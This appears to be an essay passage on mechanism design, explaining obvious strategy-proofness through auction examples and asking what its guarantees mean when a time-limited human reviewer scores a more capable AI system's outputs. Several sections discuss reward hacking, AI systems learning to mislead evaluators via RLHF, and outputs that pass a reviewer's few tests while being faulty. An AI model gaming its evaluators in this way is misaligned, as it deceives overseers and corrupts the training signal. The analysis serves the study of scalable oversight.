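# When a limited evaluator scores a more capable AI system: what remains of obvious strategy-proofness

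## Who does what when a person scores an AI system's outputs

In mechanism design, economists start from a desired outcome and look for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024) recounts how they have used it to write rules for radio-spectrum auctions, school admissions and the clearinghouse that places American medical graduates in their first jobs. Some participants cannot reason through every case of the game, and economists use the theory of obvious strategy-proofness to look for rules that protect them. People who score an AI system's outputs face a related problem. Their scores steer the system's training, so a scoring procedure is also a set of rules. But here the person with little time and patchy knowledge does the scoring, and the more capable AI system is rewarded according to the score.

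Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a program to solve a hard scheduling problem. The reviewer could not have written such a program herself. She has ten minutes to read it and run it on inputs she chooses, then records whether she thinks it is correct. Her verdict becomes the system's reward, and training makes the system more likely to produce outputs like those she approved and less likely to produce outputs like those she rejected. The process is the same for a research summary, except that she cannot run it.

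The ten-minute limit is realistic. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave ten students of computer science and electronic engineering the same amount of time. In a pilot, their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The problems came from a benchmark that supplies about 34 tests for each, written by people without a time limit.

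Developers seldom train a system directly on human verdicts, because human judgement is expensive. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect people's ratings or comparisons, fit an automated predictor (a "reward model") to them, and train the system against the predictor. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish whether an output is correct, whether a person under a time limit approves it, and what automated reward it receives. Their automated reward for programs was crude, since it depended only on passing the two simplest tests. It still correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans.

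Having people score an AI system's outputs relies on the premise that people who cannot specify a good output can often recognise one. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method's origin to this premise. The premise becomes less reliable as the work gets harder. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report that people already find it difficult to check even factual claims in AI outputs.

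### Designer, player and scorer

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' choices into an outcome, and every mechanism involves three jobs. The designer writes the rules, the player makes the choices, and the scorer computes the outcome. At an auction, the house designs and scores, and the bidders play. In the reviewer's case, the developer is the designer because he set the ten minutes, the yes-or-no verdict and the conversion of verdicts into reward. The AI system is the player, and its move is the program it submits. The reviewer is the scorer. An auction house ranks bids by arithmetic, which it can get right every time, but the reviewer's verdict depends on her attention and her knowledge of programming. The rule that actually applies to the system is therefore her verdict, including any mistakes, regardless of the written instruction.

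Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats this assignment of roles as exact. On his account, a reward function is a mechanism with a single player. The designer commits to a rule, the system under training responds with the behaviour that the rule rewards most, and "reward hacking" is a new name for an old failure, in which the rule rewards some other behaviour more than honest behaviour. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use contract theory instead, with the designer as principal and the AI system as the agent acting for the designer. Neither account requires the system to have intentions. Wang and Huang assume only that it behaves as if it maximised something. This is more plausible for a system at the end of long training against a fixed reward than for one at the start, whose outputs may be far from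 those the reward function rewards most.

Much of the work that applies mechanism design to human feedback assigns the roles differently. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) treat the people who give the ratings as the players. Each rater wants the finished system to suit her own preferences and may misreport them, while the training algorithm computes the outcome. They prove that under one existing method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case ruin the result almost completely by overstating a preference about a feature that otherwise matters to nobody. With *k* raters, any method that ensures raters cannot gain by misreporting achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best attainable average welfare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that raters may also be inattentive or ideologically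 motivated.

In these problems, the rater acts strategically and the algorithm only calculates. A capable AI system reverses these roles, so that the limited party scores and the capable party acts strategically. The two problems can also occur together, because one person can be designer, scorer and player at once. An example is a lone developer who writes a rubric, marks outputs against it, and skews the marks because she wants a model that shares her taste in code.

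### Strategy-proofness, with a second-price auction

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, describes a mechanism formally as a game tree with an outcome at every end point. A strategy is a complete plan: it names an action for every situation in which the player might have to act, including situations that never arise. Write *u* for a player's payoff, averaged over any chance moves. Her strategy *S* is dominant (strictly speaking, weakly dominant) if, for every alternative *S′* and every combination *T* of strategies that the others might use,

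*u*(*S*, *T*) ≥ *u*(*S′*, *T*).

A mechanism is strategy-proof (SP) if the honest strategy is dominant for every player, whatever her preferences happen to be.

The standard example is the sealed-bid second-price auction. Everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and does not know whether the highest rival bid is 8 or 12.

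| Her bid | Highest rival bid is 8 | Highest rival bid is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | no item, gain 0 | no item, gain 0 |
| 10 (honest) | wins, pays 8, gain 2 | no item, gain 0 |
| 13 | wins, pays 8, gain 2 | wins, pays 12, gain −2 |

In either column, no bid beats 10, and this holds whatever the rivals bid. If *r* is the highest rival bid, winning is worth 10 − *r* to the bidder and losing is worth 0. Her bid decides only whether she wins, not the price, and a bid of 10 wins exactly when 10 − *r* is positive (leaving ties aside). Garrido-Merchán calls this separation between what a player influences and what she pays the designer's central device. Nothing separates the two as cleanly for the reviewer, because the program is both the system's move and the thing she has to score.

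The argument for bidding 10 goes column by column, holding the rival's bid fixed in each. Economists call this contingent reasoning, and people are bad at it. Li reports a 1987 laboratory experiment in which subjects knew exactly what the prize was worth to them and played 30 rounds of the second-price auction. The price equaled the second-highest value in no more than 20 percent of auctions, although it would always do so if everyone bid honestly. A bidder who cannot compare case by case knows that a bid of 13 might win when a bid of 10 would not, but she does not see that in those cases she pays more than the prize is worth to her.

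Strategy-proofness can also fail on the evaluator's side of a scoring procedure, because the scheme that pays evaluators is a second mechanism and may reward them for overstating their confidence. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence and $4 for a correct one at 75 percent confidence. A wrong verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75 percent, and "unsure" also earned $2. They chose this schedule to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the reported confidence as true probability. An evaluator who is 75 percent sure expects 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = $3.50 if she reports her confidence truthfully, but 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = $7.00 if she claims certainty.

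The AI system is the player, and its honest strategy would be to submit the best output it can produce. Strategy-proofness would then require that this output score at least as well as any other it could have submitted. There are no rival bidders in this mechanism, only a scorer who happens to run different tests and overlook different things from case to case.

### Three limits on an evaluator

An evaluator can score badly for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

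A person with weak contingent reasoning has trouble laying out possible cases and comparing them, and may fail to do so even with all the facts and plenty of time. Suppose the reviewer has three minutes left and must choose between rereading the code and trying some very large inputs. The better choice depends on which faults the program is likely to have. That depends on which faults earlier reviewers caught, because training has made those rarer. If reviewers always try small inputs, the remaining faults will be ones that appear only with large inputs.

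Too little time or computing power is a different problem. A second experiment by Wen and colleagues comes close to isolating it. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which they could consult. Three to five people without a time limit had already settled the right answer from the same text, so the evaluators had the facts they needed but not enough time. Players can face this limit too. When the US Federal Communications Commission bought back broadcast rights from television stations, its software had to check interference constraints on a network of up to 3,000 nodes and 2.7 million links, and Li notes that most bidders lacked the computing power to verify that the software ran as intended.

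An evaluator who lacks information about an output's quality cannot make up for it with cleverness or patience. The annotators in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) were an experienced generalist and a specialist in code and mathematics. They still had to mark some examples "unfamiliar", and they could not guarantee that the revised answers they checked contained no new faults. Wang and Huang describe this limit by saying that quality has *N* dimensions and the evaluation covers only *K* of them, with *K* smaller than *N*. For example, a program's quality might consist of correctness on ordinary inputs, correctness on extreme inputs, speed and security. If the reviewer can judge only ordinary correctness and speed, *N* is 4 and *K* is 2.

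Wang and Huang assume that every possible evaluation, human or automated, has such a gap. But in their model, covering each further dimension takes at least a fixed amount of engineering effort, so some of what looks like missing information is due to limited engineering effort. In practice, missing information is also hard to separate from limited time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that supervision strains when an agent works faster than a person can review and when it works outside the reviewer's expertise. A person reviewing AI-written software may well face both problems at once.

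### Four meanings of complexity

A scoring rule can be "complex" in at least four senses, and an argument that holds for one may fail for the others.

The simplest meaning is the number of clauses. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists several measures of this kind, including the number of rules, the number of conditions in the longest rule and the overlap between rules. It also notes that lists of more than about ten rules become surprisingly hard to interpret.

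A short rule may still take a lot of effort to apply, because it may require a lot of bookkeeping. *Choosing Complexity* (2026), an experiment on how people choose between easier and harder tasks, describes each rule as a finite automaton, a device that moves between a fixed number of states as new items come in. The person following the rule has to remember the current state. The simplest rule in the experiment has two states and one transition, and the most complex has four states and four transitions.

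Whoever applies the rule bears both of those burdens. The player faces the computational difficulty of gaming, which is the amount of computation needed to find an output that scores well even though a better one was available.

A developer can increase the size of an automated scoring model without changing its criteria, since a large model can apply a one-line instruction and a small one can apply a long rubric. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), two strong models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged sections of research papers and preferred a model's version to the human expert's in 63.5 to 84.6 percent of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Rubrics tuned on good human writing reversed the preference. Calling the first preference a mistake assumes that the expert's section was better, which is plausible for well-chosen papers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026)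 reports a similar result from a preliminary comparison, in which capable coding agents that wrote their own rubric for judging sources agreed less with experts than a judge built under expert guidance did.

These measures can disagree about the same rule. For example, the rule "approve the program if its cryptographic fingerprint matches that of a reference program" has one clause, needs no scoring model, and can be applied instantly by a computer. With a modern fingerprint function, nobody knows a feasible way to build a faulty program that matches. The rule is still useless to the reviewer, who has no reference program. A style checklist of a hundred items is long and tedious to apply, yet a competent coder could satisfy every item with a program that does not work.

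This reversal of roles leaves two questions open. Strategy-proofness gives guarantees about players, and obvious strategy-proofness, a stricter version, was designed for players who reason poorly. The first question is which of those guarantees still hold, and whom they protect, when the scorer is the one who reasons poorly and the player is a strong optimizer. The second is whether complexity, in any of its four senses, deters a strong optimizer or helps it. A weak manipulator may give up on a rule that takes a lot of search to game, but a strong optimizer searches further, and a rule with more parts may contain more mistakes for it to find.

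## What obvious strategy-proofness guarantees, and for whom

People bid much better in an ascending clock auction than in a sealed-bid second-price auction. In a clock auction, a displayed price rises step by step, each bidder decides when to quit for good, and the last one left wins at the price then showing. Choosing when to quit amounts to choosing a bid, so honest bidders should produce the same winner and price in both formats. According to Li's survey, in the 1987 experiment the price equalled the second-highest value in 76 percent of clock auctions, compared with at most 20 percent of sealed-bid ones. Obvious strategy-proofness (OSP) is Li's attempt to define what the clock auction has that the sealed-bid auction lacks.

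### The definition, applied to two auctions

An information set is a situation in which a player must act, described by what she knows at the time. An information set *I* is an earliest point of departure between her honest strategy *S* and an alternative *S′* if play can reach *I* whether she follows *S* or *S′*, and the two strategies choose different actions there.

At *I* she may not know the exact position *h* of the game, the strategies *T* of the other players, or the outcomes *d* of any chance moves. Write *u*(*h*, *S*, *T*, *d*) for her payoff from that point on. Her strategy *S* is obviously dominant if, for every alternative *S′* and every earliest point of departure *I*,

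max *u*(*h*, *S′*, *T*, *d*) ≤ min *u*(*h*, *S*, *T*, *d*),

where the maximum and the minimum each run over every *h* in *I*, every *T* and every *d*. (Li writes supremum and infimum, to cover games with no single best or worst outcome.) A mechanism is OSP if the honest strategy is obviously dominant for every player, whatever her preferences.

Ordinary dominance compares two strategies against the same *T*. Obvious dominance allows a different *T* for each strategy, so the best outcome from deviating must be no better than the worst outcome from honesty. This test is stricter, so every OSP mechanism is strategy-proof. It also takes the best and worst cases over chance moves as well as opponents' moves, whereas ordinary dominance averages over chance moves.

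Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the clock rises in steps of 1. Her honest strategy is to stay in up to 10 and then quit.

| Where the strategies part | Best outcome of deviating | Worst outcome of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Clock shows 6; she quits instead of staying | 0 | 0 |
| Clock shows 11; she stays instead of quitting | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed bid; she writes 11 instead of 10 | 10 | 0 |

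If she quits at a price of 6, she is certain to get nothing. If she stays and follows her plan, she either wins at a price of 10 or less or leaves with nothing, so she cannot lose money. If she quits at 11, she again gets nothing, and if she stays, she can only win the item for more than it is worth to her. The clock auction passes at both prices, and the same reasoning applies at every other price.

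In a sealed-bid second-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 10 can bid 10 or 11, and the two strategies first diverge when she submits her bid. Bidding 11 could gain her 10 if her rivals bid nothing, while bidding 10 could gain her 0 if a rival outbids her. Because the best outcome from bidding 11 beats the worst outcome from bidding 10, the auction is not obviously strategy-proof, even though bidding 11 never does better than bidding 10 against the same rival bids.

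The clock auction passes only because the definition compares two plans from their "earliest point of departure", where they first differ. Honesty and the plan of staying until 11 differ only after the clock has passed 10, when a win at a low price is no longer possible. If the comparison were made at the start of the auction, the plan of staying until 11 might win at a price of 1, for a gain of 9, while honesty might win nothing, so the clock auction would fail too.

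Obvious dominance therefore depends on the order in which people act and what they know when they act. Economists often simplify a mechanism by replacing it with one in which everyone reports their preferences at once. This preserves strategy-proofness but can eliminate OSP, as when a sealed-bid auction replaces a clock auction.

Li shows that every OSP mechanism for auctioning a single item is essentially a "personal-clock auction", in which each participant repeatedly chooses between a sure outcome and a tentative one whose price keeps getting worse for her. According to Li's survey, the ascending auction is the only OSP format that also gives the item to the bidder who values it most and charges only the winner.

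### Theorem 1: a player who cannot compare case by case

The definition fits the auction that people find easy, but it is of interest mainly because Li's first theorem connects it to a particular weakness in reasoning.

A player prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to D. She chooses left or right while another player simultaneously chooses up or down. Left leads to A if he chooses up and C if he chooses down. Right leads to B if he chooses up and D if he chooses down. Left is dominant, because A beats B and C beats D. In a second game, left works the same way, but right leads to D if he chooses up and B if he chooses down. Left is no longer dominant, because right is better when he chooses down. A player who knows only that left may lead to A or C, and right to B or D, cannot tell these two games apart.

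Li defines this precisely using the player's "experience", the sequence of information sets at which she has acted and the actions she took there. Two mechanisms are indistinguishable to her if their information sets and actions can be matched one to one so that the same experiences can arise in both, and the same outcomes can follow each complete experience. She knows what might happen to her under either mechanism, but not how an outcome depends on moves she cannot see.

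By Theorem 1, a strategy is obviously dominant in a game exactly when it is dominant, in the ordinary sense, in every game the player cannot distinguish from that one.

A third-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid, shows why a sealed-bid second-price auction is not obviously strategy-proof. In both auctions, a bidder who bids 12 either wins and pays at most 12, or gets nothing and pays nothing, so this limited bidder cannot tell them apart. But suppose she values the item at 10 and her rivals bid 11 and 4. In the third-price auction, an honest bid of 10 loses, while a bid of 12 wins the item for 4. Honest bidding is dominant in the second-price auction but not in the third-price auction, which looks the same to her.

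The proof has two directions. First, if honesty is not obviously dominant, then at some departure point the best outcome of deviating beats the worst outcome of honesty. Li builds a lookalike game that starts with a hidden chance move and then runs mechanically, giving the player the bad outcome if she is honest and the good one if she deviates. She cannot tell this game from the original, and honesty is not dominant in it. Second, if some deviation beats honesty in a lookalike game, then with everyone else's moves held fixed, the two paths split at some point. Both outcomes are also possible after the matching point in the original game, so honesty is not obviously dominant there.

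By Theorem 1, obvious strategy-proofness protects a player who is weak at contingent reasoning. She can recognise her best strategy from a partial description of the rules that lists the questions she may face, the answers she may give and the outcomes that may follow. The reverse auction in which American television stations sold their broadcast rights protected owners in this way. As Li describes it, each station faced a falling series of offers. It could quit and stay on the air, or continue and either sell at the current price or receive a lower offer. An owner could see that she should quit once the price fell below what broadcasting was worth to her, without checking the software that decided when to close a sale.

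Li also proves that no coalition can deviate from honesty in an OSP mechanism and make every member strictly better off. If one could, the first member to deviate would be at an earliest point of departure, where some possible outcome of deviating would be better for that member than some possible outcome of honesty, which the definition of OSP rules out. The result covers only what happens inside the mechanism, so bribes paid afterwards can still make a joint deviation benefit every member.

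The theorem addresses weak contingent reasoning, but not a lack of time, computing power or subject knowledge. Li points out that marking the correct answers is an obviously dominant strategy in a multiple-choice mathematics quiz. Each answer has a fixed consequence, so the student has no cases to compare, but she still has to solve the problems.

### Theorem 2: a planner whose promises nobody can fully check

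A bidder may reason perfectly and still distrust the auctioneer, sometimes with good cause. Li recalls that the American residency match once wrongly told applicants that ranking programs honestly was their best strategy. Google wrongly said the same about honest bidding in its advertising auctions. Li thinks both were honest mistakes, but an applicant who believed the match's claim could still have chosen badly.

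Li imagines a planner who communicates with each participant in private. He sends one of them a question with a list of acceptable replies, reads the reply, and then either asks another question (perhaps of someone else) or announces the outcome. Mechanism design normally assumes that the planner can commit to one exact procedure. Li assumes he can promise each participant only that he will stay within some set of procedures. For any procedure outside that set, there must be some way for the participants to behave that would let her detect the breach with certainty from her own messages and the final outcome. Li calls these promises bilateral commitments.

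Suppose a bidder in a sealed-bid auction bids her true value of 10, and the highest rival bid is 6. The auctioneer has promised to charge the second-highest bid, but he charges her 9. She can't detect the overcharge, because she would have seen the same result if a rival had bid 9. She can therefore hold him only to weaker promises, such as not charging more than her own bid. If that is all he has promised, bidding 10 may leave her with no gain, and a lower bid may serve her better.

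The clock auction relies only on promises that she can check: the price never falls, a bidder who quits pays nothing, and a bidder who wins pays the price showing. As long as the auctioneer keeps these promises, her best strategy is to bid honestly, staying in until 10 and then quitting. But the promises don't guarantee her the price she would have paid without fake bidders. The auctioneer could still invent rivals to push the price from 6 to 9, and she would pay the extra 3.

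By Theorem 2, a planner can carry out a choice rule (an assignment of outcomes to everyone's preferences) with bilateral commitments exactly when some OSP mechanism implements it. The proof rests on Theorem 1. A promise that one participant can check only commits the planner to running some game that she can't distinguish from the announced one. Honesty must therefore be dominant in all of those games, which is what obvious dominance means.

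This theorem protects players from the party who runs the mechanism. It also identifies which choice rules a planner can still carry out when nobody fully trusts him. The theorem allows for a dishonest planner but assumes that he reads every reply correctly and knows which outcome he is choosing. If the two theorems applied unchanged to a reviewer scoring an AI system's programs, they would protect the AI system. Li considers OSP too demanding when the players are expert strategists and a trusted third party audits the mechanism thoroughly.

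### What people do in the laboratory

Li tested the theory in 2015 on 144 students in groups of four, using three pairs of mechanisms. The two mechanisms in each pair lead to the same outcome if everyone plays honestly, but only one is obviously strategy-proof.

The first pair was the sealed-bid second-price auction and the clock auction, for a cash prize worth a different amount to each bidder. Bidders may simply be used to clock auctions, so the second pair added an unfamiliar surcharge of up to $3, which nobody learned until the auction was over. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder won only if she beat the second-highest bid by more than the surcharge, and she then paid the second-highest bid plus the surcharge. In the clock version, the price kept rising after the second-last bidder left, until it had gone up by the amount of the surcharge.

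The third pair of games allocated four cash prizes by priority. In the OSP version, players took turns picking from the prizes that remained. In the other version, they all submitted ranked lists, and a computer picked for them in order of priority. Submitting an honest list is a dominant strategy, but not an obviously dominant one, because a player who ranks honestly might get her third choice, while she might get her second choice if she ranks it first.

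Each group played ten rounds of each mechanism it faced and saw the results after every round. For the auctions, the table gives the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid honestly. For the prizes, it gives the share of games whose outcome differed from what honest play would have produced.

| Pair | Not OSP, rounds 1–5 | Not OSP, rounds 6–10 | OSP, rounds 1–5 | OSP, rounds 6–10 |
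|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | $8.04 | $4.99 | $3.19 | $1.77 |
| Auction with surcharge | $3.99 | $3.69 | $1.83 | $1.29 |
| Sharing out prizes | 43.3% | 28.9% | 7.8% | 6.7% |

Even in the later rounds, the average sealed-bid error was larger than the profit of about $4 that the winner of a standard auction could expect under honest play. Over all ten rounds of the prize games, 93 percent of the turn-taking games ended in the dominant-strategy outcome, compared with 64 percent of the list games. When Li repeated the prize games with 404 new subjects, a single round and stakes twelve times as high, 92 percent of the turn-taking games and 60 percent of the list games ended in that outcome.

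Several established theories of strategic error cannot explain the gap, because they assume that people understand the rules and misjudge only their opponents. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponents do, so those theories predict no mistakes in either version. Li's survey mentions a rival explanation for the prize games from two other research teams, who have argued that loss aversion could produce the difference without any error of reasoning.

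The auction results face a more direct challenge. In a clock auction, unlike a sealed-bid auction, bidders watch a price rise, act while it rises, and see how many rivals are left. In theory, only acting while the price rises makes honesty obviously dominant. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, summarise an experiment that separated these features. They reran Li's two standard formats in Berlin, with his instructions and the same random values, and added three formats in between. In the first, bidders submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play out the result, with no information about who had dropped out. In the second, the replay also showed how many bidders remained. The third was a live clock auction that hid the number of remaining bidders.

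After the first three rounds, showing the clock alone accounted for about half of the improvement from sealed bids to the full clock auction. Information about rivals dropping out accounted for almost 40 percent, although in theory it is irrelevant to a bidder who knows her own value. Live bidding added the remaining 12 percent or so, which was not statistically significant. Bidding above one's value became a habit only in the plain sealed-bid auction, where about 40 percent of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than a euro, compared with fewer than 20 percent in every other format.

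Live bidding did matter at the start. In the first round, bids missed the bidder's value by roughly 12 to 15 euros in the three sealed formats and by 6 to 10 euros in the two live ones. By the second round, the formats with a replayed clock had more than made up the difference. In the surcharge auctions, the live formats had no advantage even in the first round, though by then everyone had played ten ordinary auctions.

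The money at stake at each moment may be part of the explanation. When a bidder submits a sealed bid, raising it one step above her value will rarely change who wins, so the expected cost is tiny. Once the price on a live clock has passed her value, staying in for one more step may well win her the item at a loss. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people discover a dominant strategy from feedback, rather than by looking for one or simply seeing it, and that the way the feedback is presented affects how quickly they discover it.

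That conclusion fits repeated auctions better than it fits Li's single-round prize games, where players had no earlier rounds to learn from and the gap was still 32 percentage points. The Berlin experiment left the prize games out. So there is good evidence that OSP mechanisms help people play well, but weaker evidence that they help for the reason the theory gives, especially in auctions.

### What the guarantee costs

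Some well-known procedures have no OSP version. In top trading cycles, each person starts with one object and points to the owner of the object she likes best. People whose pointing forms a closed loop trade and leave, and the rest start again. The procedure is strategy-proof, and no group can manipulate it so that all its members gain. But Li proves that no OSP mechanism can implement it with three or more people.

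Let Ann, Bob and Cat own objects A, B and C, and suppose each prefers either of the others' objects to their own. Somebody has to be the first to face a real choice. Suppose it is Ann, who likes B best and C second. If she honestly asks for B, Bob and Cat may want each other's objects, which leaves her with A. If she asks for C instead, Cat may want A, and Ann gets C. She prefers C to A, so the best outcome of lying is better for her than the worst outcome of honesty. The same argument applies if Bob or Cat chooses first, so honesty is not obviously dominant for whoever goes first.

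Stable matching has a similar limitation. A matching is stable if no two parties would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance, the standard procedure for finding a stable matching, is strategy-proof for the side that makes the proposals. But Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, report a proof by Ashlagi and Gonczarowski that stable mechanisms of this kind are not OSP except in very restrictive environments.

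This matters because economists have seen people make harmful mistakes in matching markets outside the laboratory. Li's survey cites a study of the American residency match in which 17 percent of applicants said they had not submitted their true ranking, although the programme advises honesty and almost nobody could gain by misreporting. In Hungary and Israel, some students ranked a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one. These people would benefit from an easier mechanism, but in general no OSP mechanism guarantees a stable matching.

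OSP also limits the total value an auction can guarantee when it sells several items at once. The simplest OSP method is to sell all the items as a bundle in an ascending auction. With *m* items and *n* bidders, this guarantees only the best possible total value divided by the smaller of *m* and *n*. With ten items and ten bidders, that is a tenth of the best possible value. *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Ron, 2023) proves that no deterministic OSP mechanism guarantees more, even if each bidder wants only one item or values a collection at the sum of its parts. The proof assumes that bidders never lose by taking part and that the auction never pays them. For both kinds of bidder, an ordinary strategy-proof mechanism achieves the full value and is easy to compute.

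Ron's result concerns the worst case. Average performance can be better. Li cites a result that when items are substitutes and bidders' preferences are statistically independent, some OSP mechanism always achieves at least half of the best expected value. A seller who knows roughly what people will pay can achieve this by posting prices. Ron also finds an exception to the worst-case result. If bidders value a set of items at the sum of the items' individual values, and each item is worth either nothing, a fixed low amount or a fixed high amount, then posted prices achieve the full value.

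OSP protects the participants, but a designer interested only in revenue may prefer not to provide that protection. Li's survey cites a formal argument by two other economists, Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak, that a designer might profit from complex rules that confuse unsophisticated participants.

### Grading simplicity by foresight

OSP does not require a player to reason about other people's hidden moves, but it assumes that she can plan all of her own. Pycia and Troyan illustrate this with chess. If White can force a win, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, even though nobody would call it obvious in the everyday sense. Its worst outcome is a win, and no deviation can do better.

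They therefore grade mechanisms by how many of her own future moves a player has to plan. At each turn she makes a partial plan. The plan's worst outcome, allowing for anything that might happen at the moves she has not planned, must be at least as good as the best outcome of acting differently now. If she can plan all her future moves, this condition is OSP. A mechanism is "one-step simple" if she only needs to plan the present move and the next one, and "strongly obviously strategy-proof" if she only needs to plan the present move.

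In a clock auction, a bidder needs only one step of foresight to find the honest strategy. Suppose she values the item at 10 and the price is 3. She gets nothing if she quits now, and she can't lose money by staying and planning to quit at the next price, so she stays. At 4 she reasons the same way and drops her earlier plan to quit. Her plans contradict one another, but together they lead her to stay in until the price reaches 10, which is the honest strategy. With no foresight at all, this reasoning fails because she can't rule out staying in until the price reaches 15. A posted price works even under this strictest requirement, since she decides once whether to buy and has no later moves to consider.

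In single-item auctions and similar problems, one-step simple mechanisms, which require only one step of foresight, can achieve every allocation that OSP mechanisms can. Requiring one-step simplicity is more restrictive where no money changes hands. Pycia and Troyan show that OSP mechanisms in these settings take the form of "millipede games", in which a player is repeatedly offered some outcomes that she can take for certain, and may also be allowed to pass in the hope of a better offer. Taking turns to pick prizes is an easy example. Other millipede games require a player to look many moves ahead to see that passing is right, and one-step simplicity excludes those.

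The result for auctions depends on letting the bidder revise her plan. Ferraioli and Ventre (2024), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design*, require her to stick to the moves she has planned and assume the worst about her own later moves. In their example, possible values run from $1 to $5, and a bidder who values the item at $4 plans to stay in at $2 and $3. Her honest plan fails the test because she might then foolishly stay in until $5 and lose a dollar, whereas quitting now costs her nothing.

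Under this stricter standard, a player who plans *k* moves beyond the present one can face at most *k* + 2 questions that matter in a single-item auction, and the last of them can hardly affect her own payoff. Designers then have to settle each person's outcome quickly, which can make the result much worse. In one broad class of selection problems, when each participant has 20 possible values, planning eight further moves is enough to preserve the usual guarantee of a simple algorithm that eliminates candidates one at a time. If participants plan only seven further moves, the loss in some of these problems has no upper limit.

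### Grading simplicity by contingencies

A player might also be able to handle a few contingencies but not all of them. *Obvious Strategyproofness, Bounded Rationality and Approximation* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2019) defines a scale on which she reasons case by case about *k* of the players who move after her, and compares best and worst cases over everyone else's behavior. The scale runs from OSP, when *k* is 0, to ordinary strategy-proofness, when *k* is *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of players.

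Their test problem is to divide identical jobs among *n* machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible. Each machine has an owner, and only the owner knows how fast it runs. They prove that no mechanism at level *k* can guarantee a finishing time closer to the best possible one than a factor of

(√(*k*² + 4*n*) − *k*) / 2.

With 100 machines, the factor is 10 when the owners cannot reason about contingencies at all. It falls to about 6.2 if each owner can reason case by case about ten others, and to about 1.9 if each can do so about fifty. It reaches 1 only when every owner can reason about all 99 others. Ferraioli and Ventre conclude that somewhat cleverer players improve the factor only slightly, so a designer who expects people to handle just a few contingencies loses little by assuming they can handle none.

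## What carries over when the scorer is the limited party

A player cannot beat an obviously dominant strategy by reasoning better, because every OSP mechanism is also strategy-proof. An expert bidder may not need the rising clock to see that she should quit at 10, but she will not find a better plan. Having a capable AI system as the player therefore does no harm in itself.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the rules and the payoffs. In Li's model, a fixed function turns each complete play of the game into an outcome, and a player's payoff depends only on that outcome and her own preferences. The function that the designer announces must be the one that decides the outcome, and each player must know what the outcomes are worth to her. Li also treats the game as the whole interaction. He remarks that this rules out one player sending another money or throwing a brick through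 a window after the game, and that if such moves were allowed, often nobody would have a dominant strategy.

All of these premises can fail when a reviewer has ten minutes per program. The announced rule is to approve correct programs, but she approves any that pass two or three simple tests and a quick read. She does not know what an approved program is worth to her, because that depends on faults she has not found. The developer may also use her verdict to decide what the system is allowed to do next, so the game continues after she has scored.

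### Scorers' mistakes that leave honesty intact

Li presents his first theorem as protection for a player who mistakes the game for another that looks the same to her. It also applies when the scorer misapplies the rules, as long as each of the player's possible experiences can still lead to the same outcomes.

A clerk running a clock auction might fail to notice that the last rival has quit. The winner then pays too much, but bidding honestly, by staying in until the price reached her value, was still her best plan, as it is when an auctioneer invents rivals. Suppose the clerk instead charges the winner 2 more than the price on the clock. A bidder who values the item at 10 could then pay 12 by staying in until 10, so she would do better to quit at 8. The overcharge breaks the guarantee that honest bidding is best because it creates an outcome that the announced rules excluded.

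A reviewer's mistakes, like the overcharge, break the announced rules. Those rules say that a correct program always earns approval, so the reviewer breaks them if she rejects one. The developer could instead announce that any program may be approved or rejected. The rules would then allow the reviewer's mistakes, but honesty would no longer be obviously dominant, because the best outcome of submitting a faulty program (approval) is better than the worst outcome of submitting a correct one (rejection).

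### Not knowing what an outcome is worth

Bidders have private values when each knows what the item is worth to her and nothing her rivals know would change that. Values are interdependent when the rivals' information matters too. *Prior-Free Clock Auctions for Bidders with Interdependent Values* (Gkatzelis, Patel and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of an auction of mineral rights. Each firm has run its own tests on the land, and the best estimate of what lies under it combines all the results.

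Honesty cannot be a dominant strategy in such an auction because, as *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) explains, one bidder's false report can make the auctioneer overcharge another. Suppose two firms bid for the rights, which are worth to each firm its own test result plus half its rival's. The firm with the higher report wins and pays 1.5 times its rival's report, which is what the rights would be worth to it if both results equalled that report. Firm 1's test result is 10, and it reports 10.

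| Rival's true result | Rival's report | Firm 1 pays | Rights are worth | Firm 1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 11 | −1 |

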